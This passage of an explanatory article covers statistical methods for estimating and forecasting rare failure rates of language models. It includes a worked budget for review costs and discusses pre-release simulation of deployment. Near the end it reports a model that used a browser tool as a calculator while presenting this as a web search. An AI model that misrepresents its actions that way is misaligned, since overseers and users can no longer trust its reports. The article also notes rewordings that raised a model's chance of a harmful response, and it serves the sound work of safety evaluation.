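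Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Reweighting the same outputs worked well when failures took only one form, but it could be very inaccurate on longer programs. In one case, its estimate was only 1.3% of the measured rate because the sample contained none of the programs that made up the real failures. Extrapolation was only 31% too high in that case, but in another its estimate was about one-eighth of the measured rate. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code, with automatic checks for failure.

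In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They monitor its internal activity as it writes and repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in failure.

### Forecasting from the worst observed cases

The methods that amplify failures estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, but users send new ones after deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set will be.

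They first estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

−log Q(n) = constant × n^(−k)

and fit the two unknown numbers to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The value of −log Q then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, one prompt in 100,000 will have a failure probability above 2%.

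When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tested, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one specified harmful sentence. That probability can be computed from the model without any labelling, but it excludes other ways of saying the same thing.

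The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. It also depends on just ten prompts. If a new kind of attack appears in one prompt in 50,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include it, and the fitted curve cannot predict its effect.

### A worked budget for one behaviour

Consider a hypothetical chatbot that must never tell users to stop taking a prescribed drug without consulting a doctor. The budget below makes these assumptions:

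- Reaching a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,000 training labels, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 1,000.
- First and second reviewers each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of safe responses, independently of each other.
- An expert makes the final decision, always correctly, on responses that both reviewers flag.
- The test finds no confirmed failures.

| Target rate | Training labels | First reviews | Second reviews | Expert decisions | Checking as share of total |
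|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,700 | 37 | 0 or 1 | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 37,000 | 370 | 4 | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | 370,000 | 3,700 | 37 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 3,700,000 | 37,000 | 370 | 99.9% |

As the target failure rate falls, first reviews soon take far more time than second reviews and expert decisions. At 30 seconds each, first reviews take about 310 hours for a target of 1 in 10,000 and 31,000 hours, or some 17 years of full-time work, for 1 in a million.

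This result depends on the optimistic assumption that training reduces error at roughly the exponential rate for clear-cut cases. If error instead fell with the square root of the number of labels, each tenfold reduction would take 100 times as many. Training would then need 200,000 labels to reach a target of 1 in 10,000, which is more labels than checking would need. If the labels contained a systematic error, training on them might never reach the target, but random checks by more accurate reviewers could still show that the model had missed it.

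An AI judge could do the first review, leaving people to check only the few hundred outputs it flags at the 1 in 10,000 target. The team would still have to measure how many failures the judge misses. If the judge catches about 80%, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 real failures, and finding them by random human review would take about 600,000 checks. The team would probably provoke failures instead, but those might be easier for the judge to detect than naturally occurring ones.

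### When users ask for different things

A test that finds no failures is evidence only about the mix of requests it sampled. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's users ask about side effects, and it gives the forbidden advice in 1 in 1,000 of those conversations and 1 in a million other conversations. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 91,000, so it would probably pass the test for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If a news story about a drug raises the share of side-effect questions to 15%, the same model will fail in about 1 in 6,600 conversations.

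Small changes in wording can also change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 19% when the question asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". This was the worst of 25 rewordings, so it doesn't show how much rewording usually changes the risk.

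Testing on recent conversations reduces the problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes replies to real conversations that users had with an older one. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

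The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much bigger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a prediction of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that later occurred at 35.2 per 100,000, a 21-fold error. The behaviour was using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked had a fairly modest effect between these releases. However, the same AI graders produced both rates, so failures they consistently overlooked would not have shown up as prediction errors.

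A major new feature could change requests much more than these releases did, and attackers deliberately adapt theirs. A developer who wants to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 every month needs about 37,000 first reviews each time, or 444,000 a year, but can reuse many of the original 3,000 training labels.
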